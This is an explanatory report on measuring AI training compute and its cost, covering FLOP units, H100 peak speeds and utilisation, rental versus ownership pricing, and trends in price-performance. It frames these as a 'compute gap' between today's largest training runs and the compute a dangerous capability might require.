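# The price of AI computation and the gap between current hardware and dangerous capabilities

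## The question and the units it is asked in

Developers of artificial intelligence build their systems by having thousands of computer chips do arithmetic for weeks or months. The amount of arithmetic, called *compute*, predicts fairly well what the finished system can do. Compute has grown because chips do more arithmetic per dollar each year and developers spend more. According to *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the compute used to train the largest language models grows fivefold a year and has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020.

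If AI systems become more capable as developers use more compute, some amount of compute may be enough to produce a system that can do serious harm, for instance by guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. How far is that amount from what developers use today, and how fast is the gap shrinking? Analysts can estimate today's use to within a factor of a few, but they are far less certain how much compute a dangerous system would require. For some kinds of harm, developers may already have passed that amount.

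### Quantity and speed

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines it as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the form in which computers usually store fractions. FLOP measures the amount of work done, while the speed of a chip or data centre is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). In *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, Heim (2024) gives the example of a processor that runs for a week. The number of operations it executes is its speed multiplied by the number of seconds in the week.

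Writers often confuse the two, largely because "FLOPs" can abbreviate either. A discussion under the post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* includes an example. Someone had noted that the human brain uses about 10^16 "flops" and that training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 "flops", and concluded that GPT-3 had used ten million times as much as a brain. But the brain figure is a speed and the GPT-3 figure is a quantity, so dividing the second by the first gives ten million *seconds*. On these numbers, training GPT-3 took as much computation as one brain does in a little under four months. Some older papers avoid the confusion by using the "petaflop/s-day", the amount of computation done at 10^15 FLOP/s in a day, which is 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

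### From a data sheet to a training run

A chip's peak speed is the rate it would reach if all its arithmetic units were busy on every clock tick. Nvidia's H100 is the usual yardstick, and analysts often give a data centre's size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Glenn Lockwood's *peak FLOPS*, a page of technical notes, calculates the H100's peak speed from its parts. The chip has 528 units for multiplying matrices. Each performs 512 multiply-and-add steps per tick, each step counts as two operations, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second. The product is 989 trillion FLOP/s, just under 10^15.

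That speed applies to numbers stored in 16 bits. The *number format* is how many bits represent each number, and halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. Most of the figures NVIDIA publishes also assume "sparsity", which means that two of every four values are zero and the chip skips them. Lockwood notes that the chip does no extra arithmetic in this mode. Those figures have to be halved for ordinary dense calculations.

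| H100 number format | Advertised peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Dense peak (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 32-bit | 67 | 67 |
| TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format) | 989 | about 495 |
| 16-bit | 1,979 | about 989 |
| 8-bit | 3,958 | about 1,979 |

Training once used 32-bit numbers and has moved steadily towards fewer bits. According to the Kempner Institute's *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, Nvidia's 2017 chips accelerated 16-bit arithmetic, the H100's generation 8-bit, and the next generation, Blackwell, 4-bit. Developers adopt new formats some time after the hardware supports them. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the format used for 272 notable models and projected that 8-bit training would become standard around 2028, though the largest models tend to switch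 early.

Using fewer bits also reduces accuracy somewhat. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in Nvidia's 4-bit format, on up to a trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Their best recipe had a prediction error about 1% higher than 16-bit training, and they had to keep the last 15% of the network in 16 bits to get that close. When they put every layer of the smaller model into 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. A count in FLOP doesn't reflect these differences, since it treats a 4-bit multiplication and a 16-bit one each as a single operation.

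No real run reaches peak speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Utilisation* is the share they achieve:

utilisation = FLOP in one training step ÷ (duration of the step × peak FLOP/s)

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports utilisation of about 20% for a model trained on 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips. This is lower than the 30% to 55% for runs from 2019 to 2025 listed in a comment headed *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, partly because Microsoft gave up some speed to make its runs exactly repeatable. A utilisation figure also depends on the peak used to calculate it, so the two have to be used together. Microsoft's engineers mixed 8-, 16- and 32-bit arithmetic but divided by the 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Against an 8-bit peak twice as high, the same run would score about 10%.

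The Microsoft run also gives a sense of scale. Lockwood's *MAI-1* infers 459 hours of productive computing for the main training phase, or 3.76 million chip-hours. Hence:

8,192 chips × 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.20 × 1.65 million seconds ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

This is *training compute*, the work of creating a model. By the convention in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, it covers only the final version and leaves out experiments and abandoned attempts. *Inference compute* is the work a finished model does each time it answers a question or carries out a task. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference. For inference, FLOP/s is a poorer guide to capacity, because the size and speed of a chip's memory and its links to other chips often set the limit.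 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a separate index for inference capacity, introduced in November 2026.

### The gap as a formula

Training runs of interest span from about 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 to more than 10^27 today, so analysts work in powers of ten, also called orders of magnitude. A factor of ten is one order, a factor of five is 0.7 and a factor of two is 0.3. Confusing sparse with dense speeds therefore shifts an estimate by 0.3 orders, which is worth avoiding but small beside the uncertainty about what a dangerous system needs. On this scale the compute gap is

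gap = log10(training requirement ÷ compute now used)

where the *training requirement* is the training compute that would produce a stated capability with the methods of a stated year.

One estimate of the compute now used comes from Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on the essay *My picture of the present in AI* from spring 2026. Nesov assumed that a cluster with an 8-bit peak of 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, about 200,000 H100s, ran for three months at 40% utilisation. That yields 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which Nesov thought plausible for Anthropic's Mythos model. If some capability required 10^30 FLOP, a figure chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic, the gap would be 2.9 orders of magnitude. It would be 3.3 if measured from the largest run Epoch AI had on record in mid-2026, xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the capability required only 10^26 FLOP, the gap would be negative, because developers would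 already have used more than that.

Several quantities move the gap. The compute used in a run breaks down as

compute used = spending on chips × price-performance × utilisation × run length

with *price-performance* meaning the FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI puts the growth in price-performance at 1.49 times a year and the growth in the cost of a frontier training run at 3.5 times. Multiplied together they give 5.2, close to the fivefold growth that the institute finds in training compute itself. In orders of magnitude the bill contributes about 0.54 a year and cheaper computing 0.17, so money has done roughly three-quarters of the work.

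Some of that money has paid for longer training runs, which cost more even on the same chips. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. Runs cannot lengthen indefinitely, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI suggests that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

Algorithmic progress lowers the requirement, because better designs, data and training procedures reduce the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Many analysts instead hold the requirement at its level in some reference year and scale up the compute. They use *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since that year. In Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, for example, a 15-fold increase in raw compute comes with a design change worth another factor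 of two, so effective compute increases 30-fold. Both methods give the same gap, but lowering the requirement and also using effective compute counts the same progress twice.

### Which capability

"Dangerous" is too vague to attach a number to. Developers have had to be more specific in order to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they commit in advance to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability. Biological and chemical capabilities could make weapons easier to produce and use. Cybersecurity capabilities could let attackers find and exploit software flaws at scale, in the extreme case without human direction. AI self-improvement, the automation of AI research, could speed up every other capability and make the systems harder for people to control. One can add a fourth kind, broadly superhuman ability, in which a system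 outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work and its danger doesn't depend on any one skill.

There is no reason to expect these capabilities to need the same amount of compute. For example, a computer can automatically check work on finding software flaws, so a model can practise it millions of times during training. Laboratory biology gives slower and scarcer feedback. Heim recounts that the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, generally applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

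Each capability has its own requirement and its own gap, and the gaps may close in any order. In cybersecurity, the gap may already have closed. OpenAI announced in 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its framework. We can infer little from that about how far off an autonomous AI researcher is, and even less about broadly superhuman ability.

A usable definition must also specify how much inference compute the system may use. *My picture of the present in AI* discusses a forecast about an AI agent that, given $1 million of inference per target, could produce a working attack on one of the ten most important consumer programs, such as a web browser, entirely by itself. The same model might fail with $100 per target, and one would wrongly conclude that the capability needed a larger training run.

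### Three different gaps

The formula compares the requirement with compute "now used", which is only one of three comparisons that people make, often without saying which.

The **gap to past use** is measured from the largest training run so far. It is the relevant gap for predicting what the next few models will be able to do.

The **gap to existing hardware** is measured from what the chips already installed could achieve if someone devoted them to a single run. This gap is smaller, since developers use most of their chips for other work. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knew of in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. In a hundred days at the H100's dense 8-bit speed and 30% utilisation, it could perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP, six times Nesov's figure. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a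 far larger hypothetical cluster, with 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, roughly the combined speed of all AI chips in operation when the institute made the estimate in late 2025. It could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about a hundred days.

In practice, nobody could take control of all those chips, because too many companies own them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Still, the figure for all the chips shows how much larger a single run could get without anyone making more.

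The **gap to a small budget** is the one facing a criminal group, a minor company or a poor state. Cost rises in proportion to compute, as Heim points out, so an actor with a thousandth of a leading developer's budget, paying the same prices, faces a gap a thousand times wider. If hardware prices fall by a factor of 1.49 a year, they take about 17 years to make up that difference. Algorithmic progress shortens the wait, and theft or open publication of a trained model removes it, since whoever obtains the model pays only for inference.

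With the same made-up requirement of 10^30 FLOP, the comparisons come out as follows.

| Point of comparison | Training compute (FLOP) | Gap (powers of ten) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run so far, on Nesov's estimate | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2.9 |
| Largest single data centre, 100 days | 8 × 10^27 | 2.1 |
| All AI chips of late 2025, 100 days | 5 × 10^28 | 1.3 |
| Actor with a thousandth of the leading budget | 1.3 × 10^24 | 5.9 |

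Two analysts who agreed on every input could therefore report gaps of 1.3 and 5.9 orders of magnitude for the same capability if one measured against the world's chips and the other against what a small group could afford. Those gaps differ by a factor of about 40,000 in compute.

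## Working out what a floating-point operation costs

To compare a budget in dollars with a training requirement in FLOP, an analyst must know how many operations a dollar buys. The rental method estimates this from the hourly price cloud companies charge for a chip. The ownership method adds the owner's other costs to the purchase price and spreads the total over the chip's years of use. The rental method needs fewer inputs, but the ownership method usually comes closer to what the largest developers pay, since they own their chips or rent them on private terms.

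### Starting from the rent

With 3,600 seconds in an hour, the rental method is one line:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ hourly rent

Take an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic, with its dense peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation and a rent of $2.74 an hour:

1.979 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 3,600 ÷ 2.74 ≈ 1.04 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar

At that price, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $96 million. It takes 35.1 million chip-hours, so each extra dollar of hourly rent per chip adds about $35 million. About 16,000 H100s would finish it in three months. In 16-bit arithmetic, the chip's peak speed is half as high, so at the same utilisation the run takes twice as many chip-hours and costs $192 million.

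A published benchmark provides a check on the formula. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports how fast 128 H100s train a model of GPT-3's design. The chips reached 39.5% utilisation in 8-bit, and Patel and Nishball estimate that the full training run would cost $162,000 at $1.42 per chip-hour. GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP to train, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Using that total with the benchmark's utilisation and price, the formula gives $159,000.

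The hourly price of renting an H100 is harder to establish than the arithmetic. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) took the $2.74 from an index of completed rentals on 16 October 2026. The index covers "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The median advertised price that week was $3.53. AIMultiple, which tracks posted prices, reported a median of $3.92 for November.

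The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes a price index close to the transaction figure. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the H100 at $2.82, and at that price the example run would cost $99 million. The firm averages prices from large clouds, neoclouds and marketplaces every hour, giving the large clouds more weight. It also blends in its own surveys of contract prices and rejects implausible price jumps.

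Other publishers use different prices. According to FX News Group's *ICE, Ornn plan to launch GPU compute futures contracts*, the company Ornn builds its index only from completed transactions. CF Benchmarks collects on-demand prices for a single H100 and notes that the market has no widely established reference price. An analyst who quotes an H100 rental price therefore has to name the index.

### Starting from the purchase price

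Epoch AI puts the typical price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025, down from $30,000 in 2023. Over a four-year life, or 35,040 hours, the purchase price works out to $0.74 an hour, barely a quarter of the rent.

H100s normally come in servers of eight, which need a fast network between them. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball put the price of a server at about $190,000 for a typical hyperscaler (a giant cloud company such as Microsoft or Google). Network, storage and other items brought the total to $250,000, or $31,250 per chip, which is $0.89 an hour over four years. Smaller buyers pay more. In *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (2024), Patel and Nishball priced a cluster of 1,024 H100s at $283,000 to $318,000 per server before storage.

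The hyperscaler's complete server costs $190,000, or $23,750 per chip, which is less than Epoch AI's price for the chip alone. Big buyers evidently get large discounts, and the small increase from $0.74 to $0.89 understates what the server and network add.

The money also has a cost, because the owner pays for the hardware years before it has earned its price back. Analysts handle this with a *capital recovery factor*, the yearly payment that repays one dollar with interest over the equipment's life:

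capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the interest rate and n the life in years. Epoch AI used a factor of 0.24 for servers and networks in a May 2026 model of a one-gigawatt data centre. A five-year loan at about 6.4% has the same factor. At that interest rate over four years, the $0.89 becomes $1.04.

Electricity adds only about ten cents an hour per H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives an H100 server's power as 1,275 watts per chip, plus 14% for other computing equipment. In its data-centre model, Epoch AI adds another 14% for cooling and power distribution, and assumes an average load of 71% and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

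| Costs included | Dollars per H100-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone, $26,000 over four years | 0.74 | $26 |
| Complete server, network and storage | 0.89 | $31 |
| Interest at 6.4% | 1.04 | $36 |
| Electricity | 1.14 | $40 |
| Full ownership cost, Patel and Nishball (2025) | 1.42 | $50 |
| Rent, October 2026 | 2.74 | $96 |

The building, its grid connection and its staff could account for the difference between $1.14 and $1.42, though Patel and Nishball may also have assumed a different interest rate or service life. Servers make up only 60% of the total cost of ownership of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which puts the up-front cost at $38 billion.

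Estimates of the full cost of ownership also vary. SemiAnalysis' *AI Cloud TCO Model* combines server prices, power, data-centre space and the cost of capital into an hourly cost. On that basis, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives $1.17 an hour for a large hyperscaler's H100 in July 2026 and $1.86 for Nvidia's newer GB200. The H100 figure would bring the cost of the example run down to $41 million. The GB200 has about 2.5 times the H100's peak 8-bit performance, so at the same utilisation it would complete the run for about $26 million.

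Most of the difference between the ownership cost and the rent goes to the cloud company. Some of it pays for hours when nobody rents the chip. If customers rented the chip for 80% of the hours, a cost of $1.42 per hour would become $1.78 per rented hour, leaving about a third of the $2.74 to cover profit and the higher financing costs that new neoclouds face. Rents had also risen during 2026 because demand exceeded supply, so the October figure includes a scarcity premium that the component costs don't account for.

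### How Cottier and colleagues costed past models

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) applied both methods to the period from late 2015 to the end of 2023. They selected 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out, and collected 142 hardware prices, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental.

For the ownership estimate they looked up a chip's earliest known price, multiplied it by about 1.64 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network between servers. They then let the hardware lose value by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28%. That was the rate at which newer chips were improving in price-performance, and hence making old ones less valuable. A training run bears the value that the hardware loses while the run is going on:

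hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of ten. For the $26,000 chip, this gives an hourly cost of 96 cents when the chip is new and 69 cents a year later, while the four-year calculation gives a constant 74 cents. To calculate the energy cost, they multiplied the electricity price by the chip-hours, the hardware's rated power, the average share of that power it draws (75% for Nvidia chips) and an allowance for cooling.

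On average, the AI chips accounted for 44% of the resulting cost, the rest of the server for 29%, the network for 17% and energy for 9%. The split between chip, server and network is approximate. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the network was always 19% of the hardware price, and they inferred the server's share from three Nvidia models for which they had the prices of both a single chip and a complete server.

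The cost of a frontier training run, estimated by the ownership method, grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Rental prices gave a similar growth rate, a factor of 2.5 a year, but cost estimates that were about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues preferred the ownership method for frontier models, but thought rental prices were good enough for measuring growth.

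The most expensive model they studied was OpenAI's GPT-4, whose final training run cost $40 million. Buying the hardware had cost about $800 million. Either figure can fairly be called the cost of GPT-4, because the chips kept most of their value and were later used for other work. The smaller figure is better for comparing cost per operation, while the larger one shows how much money a newcomer would have had to raise.

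Neither figure includes the cost of the researchers or their experiments. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full cost of developing four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, assuming that development used between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final training run. Staff, including their pay in shares, accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, and energy for 2% to 6%.

These results are now out of date. Cottier and colleagues extended the trend from GPT-4 and expected a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027. Epoch AI has since estimated that costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, so the earlier factor of 2.4 is a poor guide to recent spending.

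The individual estimates are also imprecise. For models trained on Nvidia chips, the 90% range runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central figure. Cottier and colleagues could compare their results with reported costs for only two models. Meta's OPT-175B cost $1.98 million according to its training log, compared with an ownership estimate of $0.7 million and a rental estimate of $1.5 million. For BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration, the project's budget implied about $1.2 million for the final run, compared with an ownership estimate of under $1 million and a rental estimate of about $2 million. Two cases are weak evidence, but the ownership estimate was too low in both.

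### Choices that change the answer

An analyst can move the $96 million a long way without making any mistake in arithmetic.

| Change to the worked example | Cost of 10^26 FLOP (millions) |
|---|---|
| None: 8-bit, 40% utilisation, $2.74 an hour | $96 |
| 16-bit at 40% utilisation | $192 |
| 16-bit at 54% utilisation | $142 |
| 8-bit with the advertised "sparse" peak, by mistake | $48 |
| Advertised rent of $3.92 | $138 |
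| Hyperscaler's ownership cost of $1.17 | $41 |
| 8-bit at 20% utilisation | $192 |

From lowest to highest, these differ by a factor of nearly five, or 0.7 orders of magnitude.

The number format causes the most avoidable errors, because the H100's advertised 16-bit peak is the same figure as its dense 8-bit peak. Someone who uses that figure for a 16-bit run and assumes 40% utilisation gets 792 trillion useful operations a second, which is 80% of the chip's dense 16-bit peak and far more than real runs achieve. Dividing the assumed working speed by the dense peak for the format in use exposes the error. A result much above 60% almost certainly means that the peak is wrong.

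Correctly switching to 16 bits also raises the cost by less than the doubling suggests. In the GPT-3 benchmark, the same 128 chips reached 54% utilisation in 16-bit and 39.5% in 8-bit, so 16-bit training cost about 1.5 times as much. Utilisation was probably lower in 8-bit because faster arithmetic leaves the chips waiting longer for data.

The trouble with list prices is that few large customers pay them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that most rentals by value run under privately negotiated contracts, and that AI developers often commit to large clusters for four or five years. Providers of on-demand chips tend to keep a price fixed for months while the share of chips in use rises and falls. List prices can therefore lag behind the market, whether it is rising or falling.

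Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity depends heavily on the assumed rental price. At the end of 2024, Anthropic was spending about $3.6 billion a year on cloud computing. Epoch AI assumed an effective price of $1.95 per H100-hour, allowing for long contracts and cheaper chips from Google and Amazon, and estimated that Anthropic was renting 209,000 H100-equivalents. At SemiAnalysis' composite rental price for that quarter, $3.91, the same spending would have paid for only 105,000.

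Analysts can check the rental price of chips against electrical power, since a given number of chips needs a known amount of power. When Epoch AI ran this check on OpenAI, the company's cloud spending implied 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its disclosed power capacity implied 1.74 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. If an analyst used list prices, the spending estimate would tend to fall well below the power estimate.

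**Sellers' margins** matter most in comparisons between companies. Nvidia's customers pay its profit as part of the price. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay a manufacturing partner, whose margin is usually smaller than Nvidia's. Epoch AI counts what a chip's main owner paid for it, which is the sale price for Nvidia chips and the procurement cost for Google's and Amazon's. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much peak performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivers 4.4 times as much. An outside buyer would probably see a much smaller advantage.

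Cottier and colleagues had to guess at Google's costs. Adding up the cost of parts gave about $2,200 for a TPU v4, and pricing it like a comparable Nvidia chip gave about $12,100, so they used the geometric mean, $5,200. For the H100, they estimated that a server cost about $8,700 per chip to manufacture, while Patel and Nishball's 2024 price for a complete server was nearly $34,000 per chip.

Mixing the two kinds of price can distort a trend as well as a single estimate. When Cottier and colleagues left out the models trained on Google's chips, their estimate of cost growth rose from 2.4 to about 3 times a year. Such a shift is a reason to check whether all the prices include the same margins. Comparing rental prices is another test, because they include the cloud company's margin regardless of who made the chip.

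The **depreciation period** is partly a forecast of how long old chips will stay useful. The $26,000 chip costs $0.99 an hour if its price is spread over three years and $0.49 if spread over six. In Epoch AI's one-gigawatt model, annual cost is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Cottier and colleagues found their estimates much less sensitive to depreciation. Faster depreciation uses up more of a chip's value during a run but also means the chip was worth less when the run began, and these effects partly cancel. Raising the depreciation rate from 0.14 to 0.18 orders of magnitude a year increased costs by only 10%.

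Recent evidence favours cloud companies' practice of writing off AI chips over six years, which financial analysts used to criticise as too slow. SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Nvidia's A100 came out in 2020, and AIMultiple still found a median asking price of $1.94 an hour for it in November 2026, so an analyst who had written it down to nothing after four years would have been wrong.

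The cost of an operation is inversely proportional to **achieved utilisation**, which published benchmarks tend to overstate. Patel and Nishball's figures come from Nvidia's own test scripts on Nvidia's own cluster. In those tests, the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 reached about 54% with 16-bit arithmetic on up to 2,304 chips, but Meta got 41% when it trained the real model on 16,000 chips. Over 2024, better software raised 16-bit utilisation on the GPT-3 test from 34% to 54% on the same hardware, so an estimate based on a chip's first months on the market will overstate its later cost.

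Utilisation measured within a training step also leaves out the time between failures and restarts. Patel and Nishball found that a cluster of 512 H100s fails about once a week even under a first-rate operator. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, the 16,000 chips in the worked example would have one about every five hours. Some stalled jobs hang for half an hour before software shuts them down. If every failure stopped the run for that long, it would lose nearly a tenth of its hours, adding about $10 million to the bill. When a developer publishes the number of chips and the length of a run, multiplying them gives the chip-hours it paid for. If that total is well above the formula's estimate, the assumed utilisation was too high or the run lost a lot of time to failures.

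## How fast the price of computation falls, and why rents rose in 2026

An estimate of a training run's cost is accurate only for the date of the prices it uses. Projecting it forward requires a rate of change, and published estimates of the growth in computing speed per dollar range from 15% to nearly 80% a year. Most of that range comes from which chips, prices and number formats the analysts chose. Chip rents can also move differently from purchase prices. Rents rose during 2026, even for models that newer chips had long since surpassed.

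### Fitting a line to price lists

To estimate the rate, an analyst collects the speed, price and release date of many chips, divides speed by price, and plots the logarithm of the result against time. If the points fall near a straight line, its slope *b* gives the rate:

log10(FLOP/s per dollar) = a + b × year

doubling time = 0.301 ÷ b

A slope of 0.122 means a doubling about every two and a half years and a tenfold gain in a little over eight.

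Good data on the price of computation are hard to find. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), by a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, describes speeds labelled "FLOPS" with no further explanation, benchmarks that gave different results after an update, and chips with many sellers but no known release price. The group looked for errors whenever a result seemed unbelievable, so it warned that any errors it had missed would tend to be ones that made the results believable.

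AI Impacts' main dataset paired launch prices with the peak 32-bit speeds of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip on which most AI runs. The best available speed per dollar rose tenfold every 10 to 16 years. As a check, AI Impacts also used archived rankings from Passmark, which runs its own speed tests, and found a tenfold gain every 12 years. This estimate tracked the 95th percentile of the 50 best-value chips, because the top entries came and went in a way that suggested errors. Over the previous quarter-century, speed per dollar for computing in general had risen tenfold every four years. But the GPU data showed no sign of a slowdown between 2011 and 2017, so the older series may have measured something different.

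The rate of improvement also depended on the number format. In 64-bit arithmetic, speed per dollar did not improve for five years, apparently because manufacturers were giving up 64-bit speed in favour of 32-bit. Anyone following only the 64-bit figures would have concluded that progress had stopped.

Epoch AI later merged two older datasets into one of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. The GPUs' 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For the 26 models that researchers commonly used for machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years, but with so few chips the interval ran from 1.54 to 3.13, and the difference could be chance. Epoch AI also suspected that laboratories had been buying better chips as their budgets grew, which would shorten the measured doubling time even if hardware improved no faster.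 It settled on an overall doubling time of about two and a half years. An earlier analysis by Bergal found a doubling time of 1.8 years in one 16-bit mode, but that figure was based on nine data points.

Moore's law, to which people often attribute these gains, is the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every two years. It describes density and doesn't directly measure price. The speed per dollar of the 470 GPUs grew slightly more slowly than that rate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, proposed a rule of 25-fold improvement every five years, which is much faster than the trend in the data.

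By 2018, fitting more transistors on a chip did little to speed up ordinary processors. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* recounts that the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson pointed out that year that the speed of a processor running a single sequence of instructions had grown 52% a year in the 1980s but was now growing 3% a year. They expected further gains to come from specialised designs. Their example was Google's first TPU, which ran neural networks 29 times as fast as an ordinary processor and used energy 80 times as efficiently.

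| Series | Chips | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 25 years before 2017 | Computing in general | 1.2 | 78% |
| AI Impacts, to 2017 | Best-value GPUs, 32-bit | 3.0 to 4.8 | 15% to 26% |
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | 470 GPUs, 32-bit | 2.46 | 33% |
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 2.07 | 40% |
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | Best-value GPU of each month | 2.95 | 26% |
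| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | 1.7 | 49% |

### What buyers got for their money from 2023 to 2025

A list of chips on sale gives a best-seller and a failure the same weight. The 49% figure, which also lies behind the growth factor of 1.49 in the earlier breakdown of training compute, comes from a series that Epoch AI published in 2026 and weighted by sales. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 it calculates

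performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

with both sums running over 24 chips. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 scores 1.58 × 10^16 in both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. A new chip therefore gains nothing in this series merely by offering a shorter format at double the speed.

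After adjusting for inflation, the average dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which means the amount doubles every 1.4 to 2.3 years. Without the inflation adjustment, the growth rate is 45%. A line through only the first and last quarters would rise 40% a year, so the fit depends somewhat on the quarters in between.

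Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then faster, until it was roughly doubling each year. The quarterly sales figures explain the jump. In the table below, an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1.

| Quarter | Share of spending on H100 and H200 | Share on GB200 and GB300 (Blackwell) | Average performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 48% | 0% | 0.9 |
| Spring 2024 | 70% | 0% | 1.0 |
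| Late 2024 | 51% | 20% | 1.3 |
| Spring 2025 | 14% | 60% | 2.0 |
| Late 2025 | 1% | 79% | 2.3 |

Almost all of this came from buyers moving from the H100 to the GB200, which scores 1.76, and then to the GB300, which scores 2.33, rather than from price cuts on existing chips. The earlier upgrade from the A100 to the H100 brought only about a quarter more computation per dollar in 2023. *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) blames that small gain on how much more Nvidia charged for the H100. The timing of the jumps therefore depends on Nvidia's pricing as well as its engineering.

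Twelve quarters with only one change of hardware generation are weak evidence for a long-run rate, but a longer comparison supports it. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times what Nvidia's P100 cost at its launch in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast, so it provides about 37 times as much computation per dollar. Over nine years, that is also an increase of 49% a year.

The series uses peak speeds, which overstate the GB300's performance in particular. That chip is no faster than the GB200 in 8-bit arithmetic. Its higher score comes from 4-bit arithmetic, in which it is 1.5 times as fast, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*. For a developer training in 8 bits, the GB300's score drops from 2.33 to about 1.55, and the average for late 2025 from 2.3 to about 1.9. On that basis, a dollar bought roughly twice as much computation at the end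 of the period as at the beginning, instead of two and a half times as much.

The price estimates are even rougher, because Epoch AI updates the H100's price each year but uses a single price for every other chip, which misses later discounts and increases. Its prices exclude the server, and it counts chips when the maker sells them, which may be months before anyone switches them on. The series stops at the end of 2025 because later sales estimates were incomplete.

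### Rents during 2026

Rental prices rose in 2026. EconoTimes reported an index of completed H100 rentals at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, up 4.6% in 30 days from about $2.62. Rents on newer chips rose faster. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news item from December, cites figures from the data company Silicon Data for the B200, a Blackwell chip. The B200's spot price, the rate for renting immediately without a long commitment, rose 28% between May and November, clearly more than rents on the H100 and A100.

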